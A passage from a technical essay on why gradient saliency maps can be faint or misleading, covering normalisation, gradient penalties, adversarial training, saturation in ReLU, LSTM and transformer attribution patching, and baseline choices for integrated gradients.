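There is also a halfway case, in which the normalisation is inside the network but the backward pass treats the image's mean and standard deviation as constants. Let m and s be that mean and standard deviation, uᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/s the normalised pixel, and gᵢ the derivative of the output with respect to uᵢ. The full derivative is

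∂f/∂xᵢ = (1/s) · (gᵢ − mean(g) − uᵢ · mean(g·u)),

whereas the shortcut keeps only gᵢ/s. It still grows as 1/a when the contrast falls, but gradient × input no longer has to sum to zero. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, hold such statistics fixed in the first layer of one of their networks and accordingly call its input gradient a surrogate.

### Rescaling weights that leaves the function unchanged

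These effects are easy to confuse with a well-known property of weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling changes the gradients used in training but not the input gradient, which depends only on the function.

Take S = v · ReLU(wx) with x = 1.

| | w = 2, v = 3 | w = 20, v = 0.3 |
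| --- | --- | --- |
| Output S | 6 | 6 |
| Input gradient ∂S/∂x | 6 | 6 |
| Weight gradient ∂S/∂w | 3 | 0.3 |
| Weight gradient ∂S/∂v | 2 | 20 |
| Gradient at the hidden neuron | 3 | 0.3 |

Small weights in one layer do not necessarily make a saliency map faint, because larger weights in the next layer can compensate for them. Scaling up the last layer's weights scales up the logits and their gradients, because no later layer can offset the change.

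Some saliency methods stop the backward pass inside the network. The gradient with respect to a hidden neuron depends on the neuron's arbitrary scale. The gradient with respect to a word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word, also depends on an arbitrary scale, because the next layer can undo any rescaling of the embedding. Multiplying the gradient by the activation, as Grad-CAM does, cancels the scale factor.

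### Ordinary training tends to enlarge gradients

For a ReLU network without biases, the logit difference d between two classes equals the sum of gradient × input. A sum of products is at most the product of the two ℓ2 norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

‖∇d‖ ≥ |d| / ‖x‖.

A digit with about 100 white pixels has a norm of 10. If training raises d on that image from 0.1 to 20, the smallest possible gradient norm rises from 0.01 to 2.

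Biases remove this guarantee for individual images, but a weaker one remains. If d is 20 on one image and −20 on another at a distance of 10, the slope must be at least 4 in magnitude somewhere on the straight line between them. A network that separates the classes by wide margins must therefore be steep somewhere, but it can be flat at both of the images used to compute saliency maps.

Small gradients go with little learning to some extent, since a network whose logits hardly vary has small gradients nearly everywhere. Inferring little learning from small gradients is much less reliable, because people often train networks to have small gradients.

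### Training that shrinks gradients

The direct way is to penalise them. Ross and Doshi-Velez minimise

L + λ‖∇ₓL‖²,

where L is the cross-entropy loss and ∇ₓL its input gradient. The idea goes back to work by Drucker and Le Cun in 1992, who called it double backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez wanted networks that resist adversarial examples, the deliberately altered images that defensive distillation was meant to counter. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in various fonts. Stronger penalties gave smaller gradients, and very strong ones made the network learn badly. They chose λ so that a network kept at least 97 per cent of its normal accuracy, and mostly saw no significant loss. The penalised networks also had smoother maps, which they judged by eye to be easier to interpret.

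This penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, so a network could in principle reduce it just by becoming more confident. That does not seem to have happened here, because the penalised networks gave higher probabilities to the classes they did not predict.

The penalty also depends on the input units. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides the squared gradient by 65,025, so the same λ gives a penalty 65,025 times weaker. Etmann and colleagues, who used the same kind of penalty, varied λ from 10 to 180,000 on handwritten digits and from 10⁴ to 10⁷ on ImageNet. It is hard to judge the strength of a penalty from such values without knowing the pixel scale.

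Adversarial training shrinks gradients less directly. It trains the network on the worst change to each image that stays within a budget ε per pixel. For a small budget the loss is roughly linear, and the worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The worst-case loss is then approximately

L(x) + ε · Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ|,

the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of its gradient.

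Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow, and the budget and the weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, this one minimises the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. The result counts against using gradient size as a measure of learning, because the classifiers being compared all perform equally well.

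Their experiments agree, as do those of Ross and Doshi-Velez, although both papers give the norms in plots rather than as figures.

| Network and data | Training | Accuracy | Gradient size compared with ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden layer, artificial two-dimensional data (Lunk and colleagues) | variant of adversarial training, with weight decay | approaches the best possible 80% as data grow, as does ordinary training | average ℓ1 norm smaller by orders of magnitude |
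| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 (Lunk and colleagues) | adversarial, small budget | comparable | ℓ1 norm clearly smaller |
| ResNet50, ImageNet (Lunk and colleagues) | adversarial, small budget | comparable | ℓ1 norm clearly smaller |
| Small convolutional network, house numbers (Ross and Doshi-Velez) | gradient penalty | at least 97% of normal | smaller |

On ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255, most entries of the gradient were extremely close to zero but very few were exactly zero. A map of this gradient would look nearly black on the ordinary network's scale.

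Adversarial training does not always have this effect. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their adversarially trained networks had gradients about as large as those of ordinary networks. This may be because they used a cruder attack, a single step with a large budget of 0.3, and mixed the altered images with normal ones. They also found that the mean gradient size can differ greatly from the typical size. In defensively distilled networks, the loss gradient vanished for most images but was so large for the rest that the mean was the highest of any network they compared.

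### Size, pattern and accuracy come apart

Smaller gradients often come with clearer maps. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with edges and other features that people notice, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Etmann and colleagues found something similar using gradient penalties. They measured alignment, defined as |Σ xᵢ · ∂ᵢf| / ‖∇f‖, which is large when the map resembles the image. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with the network's robustness, but alignment and robustness were not visibly correlated across individual images.

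Alignment does not change if the whole gradient gets smaller, but Etmann and colleagues note that it depends on how one represents the image. The numerator of alignment is the sum of each pixel value times its gradient. This sum must be zero for a contrast-normalising network, so alignment is zero however clearly the saliency map traces the object.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), gradients were most perceptually aligned at an intermediate level of robustness. Networks trained to be excessively robust lost both accuracy and alignment.

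Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the feature maps after an early layer. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated each gradient map was. The index is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and near 1 if a few pixels hold nearly all the brightness.

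| Data | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gini index of the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 |
| | adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 |
| | adversarial, blurred | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 |
| | adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 |
| | adversarial, blurred | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 |
| ImageNette | ordinary | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 |
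| | adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 |
| | adversarial, blurred | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 |

The networks with more concentrated maps were less accurate. In a survey, 65 graduate students rated whether the maps gave enough information to understand a decision. The ordinary networks' maps scored 2.08 out of 5, compared with 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. Some students described the adversarial maps as sharp but incomplete. Anyone who used these maps to judge which network had learned the most would have picked the wrong one, at least if the standard is accuracy on normal images.

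Bhusal and colleagues do not report gradient norms, and the Gini index ignores overall size, but another of their measures depends on it. They use the ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits to conclude that adversarial training makes maps less stable relative to the output. Halving all the logits doubles this ratio without altering any map's pattern. An adversarially trained network's logits change less when the input changes slightly, so part of the reported instability could be an effect of scale. The ratio also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original attribution, which penalises sparse maps because many of their values are near zero.

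The gradient's size and concentration can also change separately. When Lunk and colleagues limited the attack by its overall ℓ2 norm instead of per pixel, adversarial training still affected the gradient's size, but a scale-free measure of its sparsity hardly changed.

### Which comparisons of magnitude are legitimate

Within one map, if two pixels are in the same unit and one has a gradient three times as large as the other's, the output is three times as sensitive to it. Regions can be compared by their average gradient or by the sum. If all gradients have the same sign, a faint region of 400 pixels at 0.01 adds up to 4, while a vivid region of 10 pixels at 0.2 adds up to 2. Brightening every pixel in the faint region slightly would therefore change the output more than brightening every pixel in the vivid region by the same amount.

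Raw gradients of a logit difference can be compared between two images on the same network as local sensitivities per unit of brightness. If the network normalises contrast, however, scaling an image's contrast by a scales its gradient by 1/a, so the lower-contrast photograph will tend to have the brighter map simply because of its contrast. In that case it makes sense to multiply each gradient by the standard deviation of its image first, which cancels the factor 1/a.

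Two networks need the same input units and resolution, and even then the scale of their logits may differ. Etmann and colleagues use a quantity that removes this last problem, the logit difference divided by the norm of its gradient,

d / ‖∇d‖,

taking the smallest value over all rival classes. It estimates how far the image must move before the decision changes. With d = 10 and a gradient norm of 5 the distance is 2, and it is still 2 if someone halves all the logits. On 1,000 validation images each from ImageNet and the handwritten digits, the estimate correlated closely with the distance that a strong attack actually needed. At equal d, then, the network with the fainter map is the one whose decision is harder to overturn with a small change, which is hardly a sign that it learned less.

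Different types of input have no common unit. If a medical model's output changes by 0.02 per year of age and by 0.5 per unit of brightness in a scan, the two numbers can't be usefully compared. One can multiply each gradient by a realistic change, say ten years and 0.1 of brightness, to get estimated output changes of 0.2 and 0.05. But this assumes that the output is linear over that range, and it is just as easy to change the input and run the model again.

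## Saturation: zero gradients on features the network uses

The gradient on the toy digit network's closed top is zero because the function is flat with respect to that feature around the input, so it stays zero whatever output or input units are chosen. The same thing happens in much larger networks.

### A car with two wheels

The standard example has two inputs and one hidden neuron:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

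*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to show how a gradient can miss a feature. Suppose x₁ and x₂ record whether the front and rear wheels are visible in a photograph, and f is the network's score for the class "car".

| Visible wheels | (x₁, x₂) | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | After the ReLU | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
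| both | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| rear only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| front only | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With both wheels visible, the sum inside the ReLU is −1. Raising or lowering either input by 0.01 keeps the sum below zero, so the score stays at 1 and both gradients are 0. Gradient × input is therefore also 0. The saliency map is black on both wheels, even though they are the only inputs the score depends on. Covering one wheel leaves the score at 1, but covering both lowers it to 0.

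Integrated gradients do better here. With a baseline of (0, 0), the straight path runs through the points (t, t), where the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 2t. Each gradient is 1 while t is below 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average along the path is 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so each wheel gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the whole change in f.

### Flatness and redundancy

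This example combines two problems that can also occur separately. The function is flat around (1, 1), so small changes have no effect. The wheels are also redundant, so removing one has no effect as long as the other remains.

| Function and input | Gradient | Change if x₁ = 0 | Change if x₂ = 0 | Change if both are 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) at x₁ = 2 | 0 | −1 | no x₂ | no x₂ |
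| Redundant: max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both: the two wheels at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Removing a feature reveals its effect when the gradient is zero only because the function is flat around the input, but removing features one at a time is not enough when they are redundant. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that such tests can underestimate a feature's importance for the same reason gradients do. Each wheel still counts as a used feature, because covering it changes the score of any photograph in which the other wheel is already hidden.

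Integrated gradients can assign all the attribution to one of two redundant features. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.9) with a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ is the larger input along the whole straight path after the baseline, so its attribution is 1 and that of x₂ is 0. *IG2* (2024), which proposes a curved path instead of a straight one, uses the same function to show this kind of zero attribution.

### The sensitivity axiom

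Sundararajan and colleagues formalized the complaint about flatness as a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and the network's predictions for them differ, an attribution method must give that feature a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this requirement for the closed top in the toy digit network, where opening the top lowers the score by 1 but the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients always satisfy it, because their attributions must add up to the change in the prediction and only the feature that differs can receive a nonzero attribution.

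A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires zero attribution for any feature the function does not depend on. Plain gradients do satisfy this axiom, since the gradient is always zero for a feature the network ignores. But the gradient can also be zero at a particular input for a feature the network uses.

Sensitivity(a) covers flatness but not redundancy. In the car example, the axiom doesn't apply to the baseline (0, 0), which differs from the input in two features, or to (0, 1), which differs in one feature but gives the same prediction. Completeness is stronger because it requires the attributions from (0, 0) to add up to 1, but it doesn't settle how to divide that total. A path that raises x₁ before x₂ attributes all of it to the front wheel, while the opposite order attributes all of it to the rear wheel. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path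 that always gives equal shares to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. The network's outputs therefore determine the total of 1, but the equal split depends on the choice of path.

A zero gradient is the right answer for someone who wants to know the effect of small changes, and that person has no reason to accept Sensitivity(a). But the violation of Sensitivity(a) matters for premise 3 of the inference from a faint map, the step from low local sensitivity to the claim that the network does not use the feature.

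### Finite differences in place of derivatives

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, keeps the backward pass but replaces the derivative at each nonlinear neuron with a finite difference. It needs a reference input, which plays the same role as a baseline. The network runs once on the reference and once on the actual input, and the method records how much every neuron's activation changed. For a neuron y = g(x), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule then uses the multiplier

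Δy / Δx

instead of the slope g′(x). The multipliers combine layer by layer just as derivatives do under the chain rule. Multiplying the result by the change in an input gives that input's attribution.

In the car example with reference (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, whereas its derivative at (1, 1) is 0. Each wheel enters the sum with a weight of −1, and the ReLU enters f with a weight of −1, so each wheel's multiplier is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so each wheel's attribution is 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients.

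DeepLIFT takes less computation than integrated gradients, which need many gradient evaluations along the path. But its attributions depend on the network's implementation as well as on the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold in general for finite differences, so two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different DeepLIFT attributions.

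The Rescale rule also assigns zero to some inputs that matter. For example, min(x₁, x₂) equals 1 at (1, 3), and setting x₂ to zero lowers the output to 0, so x₂ matters. With (0, 0) as the reference, gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule all assign x₂ zero, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the reference. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, averages the effect of positive changes with and without the negative ones, and assigns each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and consider it somewhat subjective whether an equal split is better.

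The same weakness can appear with a trained network. Shrikumar and colleagues trained one on artificial DNA sequences. One of its tasks was to detect whether two short patterns were both present, which resembles taking a minimum. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule all occasionally assigned no importance to one of the patterns in sequences that contained both. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

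### From a black image to a photograph

The best-known evidence of how far real networks saturate is in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. They tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 22 layers and 1,000 classes, on 30 random ImageNet photographs. They multiplied every pixel by a factor α and raised α from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class flattened before α reached 1 for all 30 photographs, and by about 0.2 for most.

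Some of this saturation could come from probabilities flattening near 1, but it also occurred in images whose final probability was well below 1. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too. As α grew, the activations stopped getting much closer to their final values.

One photograph shows the effect on a saliency map. GoogLeNet recognised a reflex camera with a probability of 0.994, but most of the map's bright pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas of the photograph, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997. At low values of α, the gradients were much larger and the brightest pixels were on the camera.

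They also compared the gradient at the original image with integrated gradients on 100 photographs in which covering the object lowered the score substantially. Integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the object's bounding box in 82 of the photographs, by 8.4 percentage points on average. This modestly supports the idea that gradients earlier on the path are more informative. However, the test favours maps that highlight the object, and the background may also help a network classify the image.

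A flat curve does not mean that every pixel's gradient is zero, though. The slope of the curve at α is

dS(αx)/dα = Σ xᵢ · ∂ᵢS(αx),

a sum over all the pixels. It can be zero because positive and negative terms cancel. A contrast-normalising network has a perfectly flat curve for every α above 0, and its gradients grow towards the black end. *IG2* makes a similar point geometrically: in a saturated stretch, the gradient and the path point in dissimilar directions.

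Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured this effect on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using the logit of the labelled class. They split each path at the point where the logit had made 90 per cent of its total rise. By completeness, the attributions from the early part sum to 90 per cent of the rise and those from the late part to 10 per cent. They then compared the absolute values of the attributions.

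| Network | Average α at the split | Size of late attributions relative to early (ℓ1 norm) | Cosine similarity of early part to the full map | Cosine similarity of late part to the full map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The late part of the path, where the logit hardly changed, therefore dominated the map in all three networks. Its attributions mostly cancelled out when summed, but they were still visible in the map. In the one path that Miglani and colleagues plot in detail, the gradient's magnitude peaked where the logit rose and then stayed well above zero.

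The late gradients also ranked pixels less well. Miglani and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels and, separately, the lowest-ranked ones, then measured the area between the two resulting curves of the network's output. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the early part of the path alone, 0.249 with the full path and 0.157 with the late part alone. The order was the same for the other two networks. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also argues that gradients are better where the logit is rising, and proposes a path method that concentrates on that region.

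Even with saturation, the gradient of these image classifiers at the original image is often still fairly large, so the map is not usually black. But the gradient ranks the pixels poorly, and a relevant part of the object can be dim while irrelevant pixels are bright. Rescaling the score cannot explain this localised faintness.

### Bounded activations and inactive ReLUs

The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), two older activation functions, flatten at both ends. The slope of a sigmoid is the same p(1 − p) that shrinks probability gradients, so it is never more than 0.25. The slope of tanh at an input of 5 is only 0.00018. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so ten sigmoid layers multiply the gradient by at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth, unless large weights compensate.

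A ReLU is completely flat for negative inputs, though not for large positive ones, and this is how the car example saturates. The hidden neuron detects missing wheels, so it is off when the wheels are there. The score stays high because the neuron is off, but no gradient passes through it. If a neuron is off for every realistic image, its zero gradient is not misleading, because the neuron plays no part in any decision.

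*A-FMI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that Grad-CAM inherits the saturation problem because it uses gradients with respect to feature maps. Whether it does depends on what comes after the last convolutional layer. VGG19 has several fully connected layers there, with ReLUs between them that block gradients when they are off. In ResNet-50, the class logit is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps, so its gradient with respect to them is the same for every image. Saturation in earlier layers can still affect how the feature maps respond to the pixels, but Grad-CAM does not differentiate that far back.

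### Early time steps in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. In the common LSTM design, a "forget gate" with a value between 0 and 1 controls how much of the memory is kept at each step. The gradient of the final output with respect to an early input is a product with one factor for each step in between. If each factor is 0.9, the product over 70 steps is about 0.0006.

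In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested how this affects saliency maps. They generated sequences of 100 steps with 100 random values at each step, and marked each sequence's class by adding 1 to a block of values or subtracting 1 from it. The block came early (steps 0 to 30), in the middle (30 to 70) or late (70 to 100). They compared a plain LSTM with several variants, including their own, which uses input-cell attention to give each step direct access to earlier inputs. The table gives each network's accuracy and, in brackets, a measure of how well its saliency map matched the data, where 1 is a perfect match.

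| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain LSTM | 53.4% (0.000) | 98.6% (0.000) | 100.0% (0.019) |
| LSTM with max pooling over time | 99.9% (0.002) | 100.0% (0.001) | 100.0% (0.002) |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100.0% (0.048) | 100.0% (0.048) | 100.0% (0.045) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100.0% (0.103) | 100.0% (0.124) | 100.0% (0.110) |

The plain LSTM's result for the middle block shows that a faint map does not always mean the network has failed to learn a feature. The network classified 98.6 per cent of the sequences correctly, and only that block contained information about the class, yet the match was 0.000. The match was also 0.000 for the early block, but there the network was close to guessing and had not learned the feature. The two cases therefore differ in accuracy but not in match score.

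The early block gives the inference some support. Training sends gradients back through the same chain of steps as computing a saliency map, so if the product is tiny from the start of training, the network will struggle to learn from early inputs. In a recurrent network, a map that is dark at early steps is therefore some evidence of a failure to learn, although the middle block shows how easily such a map can mislead.

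The measure of the match takes the smaller of the map's value and the input's absolute value at each position, sums these, and divides by the sum of the larger values. As defined, it has a scaling problem, because multiplying the whole map by a small number pushes the result towards zero even if the pattern is right. But the paper's example maps show the plain LSTM's brightness concentrated in the last few steps, so scale is probably not the whole explanation.

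A second experiment, by Ismail and colleagues, does not depend on that measure. They trained networks to recognise what task a person was doing from brain scans taken during the task and then during a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it held no useful information. But over 70 per cent of the plain LSTM's most salient features came from the rest period. Removing those features lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2 per cent, whereas removing the features ranked highest in the input-cell network's map lowered it by 6 per cent, so the LSTM's own map had underrated features it relied on.

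### Attribution patching in transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which pass information between words through attention. At each position in the text, an attention head compares a query vector with a key vector at each available position. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, and the head gathers information from each position in proportion to its weight. When one weight is close to 1, small changes to the query or to any key barely affect that weight.

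Researchers often use activation patching to measure how internal parts of a language model, such as attention heads and neurons, affect its output. They run the model on a prompt, then run it again with one activation replaced by its value from a reference prompt that has a different answer. The change in the output is the effect of that activation. Because each activation needs its own run, testing them all takes a lot of compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

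Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an activation n and an output measure L, the estimate is

(n_reference − n_original) · ∂L/∂n,

with the derivative taken on the original prompt. This is gradient × input moved inside the network, with the reference prompt as the baseline, and it has the same blind spot.

Suppose a head's score for one word exceeds the combined score of the others by a margin of 10, which gives that word a weight of 0.99995. The slope of the weight with respect to the margin is then 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. If patching the key changes the margin from 10 to −10, the weight falls by almost 1, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0009, which is about a thousand times too small.

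Kramár and colleagues compared the estimated and true rankings of activations by effect in the open model Pythia-12B. Many activations with large true effects, especially queries and keys, were ranked low by the estimate. In many of these false negatives, patching changed the attention weights considerably, which suggests saturation. Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. It takes less computation than two forward passes and removed most of the false negatives here.

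Kramár and colleagues also describe false negatives that flatness does not cause. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1, but overstating the size of the indirect effect by 11 per cent reduces the estimate to 0.01. To guard against this, they repeat the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

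The evidence for cancellation is weaker. Of the three most prominent false negatives that this second repair corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so it needs a different explanation.

Despite these failures, attribution patching found important activations with less compute than every other fast method Kramár and colleagues tried, and the repairs improved it further. They recommend using it to list candidates and then actually patching each one. This removes false positives but cannot recover important activations missing from the list. To estimate how much the list misses, they patch random groups of the remaining activations.

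Integrated gradients offer another fix. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies them to edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between parts of a model to find the circuit responsible for a behaviour. The modified method adds up gradients over blends of the original and reference inputs, rather than using only the gradient on the original prompt.

This also removes a zero gradient that comes from the choice of metric rather than from the model. Some researchers measure the effect of patching with the KL divergence, which tells how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. Before any patching, the two are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero for every connection. Taken at face value, these gradients would mean that no part of the model matters.

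More recent work treats the problem as established. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), on editing the knowledge stored in language models, adopts the integrated version because saturation makes the plain one miss key intermediate parts of a circuit. This justifies the choice of method but is not a measurement of how often the plain version fails. The comparison by Kramár and colleagues is better evidence, but Pythia-12B is small by current standards, so the error rate in today's largest models remains uncertain.

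### How common is saturation?

The degree of saturation varies with the network and the data. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an LSTM language model saturated much like GoogLeNet. When Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the word vectors from zero to their normal size, all but one of 20 prediction curves were flat by the end. In one sentence, the model predicted "than" after "more" with a probability of 0.53. Integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66, while the plain gradient gave it −0.0009. But in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the curves flattened only over the last tenth of the scaling path.

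Saturation seems to be rare on handwritten digits. Shrikumar and colleagues took a convolutional network with 99.2 per cent accuracy and used several attribution rules to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. They concluded that saturation is not common on this dataset because integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input. The comparison is somewhat indirect, since the two rules could do equally well overall and still differ on particular images. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that saturation explains the dim cross-bar in Kumar's misread 4.

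Saturation can prevent a network from training well, but it also occurs in good networks such as GoogLeNet. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features stay large early in training and shrink only once the network has learned the features well enough to put the input far from the decision boundary. If this is right, a near-zero gradient on a relevant feature can mean that learning has finished. This is still a hypothesis, and it cannot hold everywhere, since the plain LSTM had a dark map and near-chance accuracy on the early block.

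### Saturation and noisy maps

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) object in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that researchers built several attribution methods on the idea that saturation or abrupt changes in the gradient make saliency maps noisy, but never tested that idea rigorously. They propose that irrelevant features cause the noise instead. A ReLU passes on any positive signal, relevant or not, so these features get all the way through the network and leave nonzero gradients on their pixels.

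To test this, they replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on these images. The patch held no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed, yet the saliency maps were consistently nonzero on it. In another experiment, on 100 images, they switched off activations inside a network and found that switching off those on the object affected the decision much more than switching off those on the background. Both kinds of activation nevertheless seemed to be passed through the network about equally often, although they judged this by eye and left measuring it for later work.

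The random patch is good evidence that a bright pixel can be irrelevant. It is not evidence against saturation as a cause of the opposite error, dark pixels on relevant features, which is the error that matters when drawing conclusions from a faint map. The two causes may well work together. Once the output has stopped responding to the features that decided it, the remaining gradients come largely from weaker signals, including irrelevant ones. That would fit Miglani and colleagues' finding that attributions from the saturated part of the path are noisier and rank the pixels less well.

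## Zeros and artefacts produced by the attribution rule

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, which avoids the zeros caused by saturation but creates other zeros that depend on the baseline. Other attribution rules also produce low scores, and some high ones, that have little to do with what the network learned.

### Multiplying by zero

Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the input value xᵢ, so an input value of zero always gets an attribution of 0, however strongly the network responds to it. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any input value equal to its baseline x′ᵢ also gets 0.

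This sometimes improves the map. In the toy digit network, it removes the irrelevant corner pixel, which was the only bright one on the gradient map.

A network can also use black pixels as evidence. MNIST, the usual dataset of handwritten digits, shows them in white on black, and the black gap at the top of an open 4 helps distinguish it from a 9. Even if a network relies heavily on that gap, gradient × input gives every pixel in it a score of 0, as do integrated gradients with a black baseline. If the digits were black on white, both methods would give the strokes a score of 0 instead.

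The same thing happens in photographs. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, computed integrated gradients for Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, and found that a black baseline left the black parts of a killer whale dark in the attribution map. Any other single-colour baseline gives zero attribution to pixels of its own colour. They also describe a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is zero and a patient's blood sugar is zero, the attribution is zero, although that level would be fatal.

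This behaviour is partly intended. The baseline stands for missing features, which shouldn't look important. That reasoning is good when the baseline value really does mean absence, as with padding in a short text, but poor for a killer whale, where black is the actual colour of the back.

### Other baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternative baselines. The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to the allowed value farthest from its own. Other options are a blurred copy of the image and random noise, either uniform over the allowed range or Gaussian around the original image. They suggest averaging the attributions over many noise images, because a single one can match some pixels by chance and so give them zero attribution.

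To see how much the choice matters, suppose a linear score rises by 2 per unit of brightness at every pixel, so the plain gradient is 2 everywhere. The table gives integrated gradients for three pixels, each well inside an area of uniform brightness.

| Baseline | Dark back (0.05) | Water (0.40) | White patch (0.95) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| White | −1.9 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
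| Maximum distance | −1.9 | −1.2 | 1.9 |
| Blurred copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise, averaged | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gaussian noise around the image, averaged, no clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blurred copy gives zeros in uniform areas because blurring leaves them unchanged. This is an extreme case of the bias towards pixels that differ from their neighbours, which Sturmfels and colleagues point out in blurred baselines. The Gaussian baseline gives zeros because the noise is equally likely to lie above or below the pixel's value. A single draw of uniform noise does not systematically give zero attribution to any one colour, but for a linear score the average attribution over draws is zero for a pixel of medium brightness.

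The maximum-distance baseline gives large scores to all three pixels, but Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains a lot of information about the original image and so does not represent missing information. Averaging over a distribution of baselines still requires choosing the distribution. Sturmfels and colleagues do not settle on a best baseline, and they consider quantitative comparison of baselines an unsolved problem.

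The path from the baseline to the input also affects the saliency map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) replaces the straight line, which changes all pixels together, with a path that brings in the least important ones first. For a photograph of a flower pot, this reduced the noise outside the pot.

### The constant-shift test

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether a map changes when only the encoding of the image changes. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0.

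The second network needs no training. A first-layer neuron computes wᵀx + b. If every input shifts by a vector m, changing the bias to b − wᵀm gives

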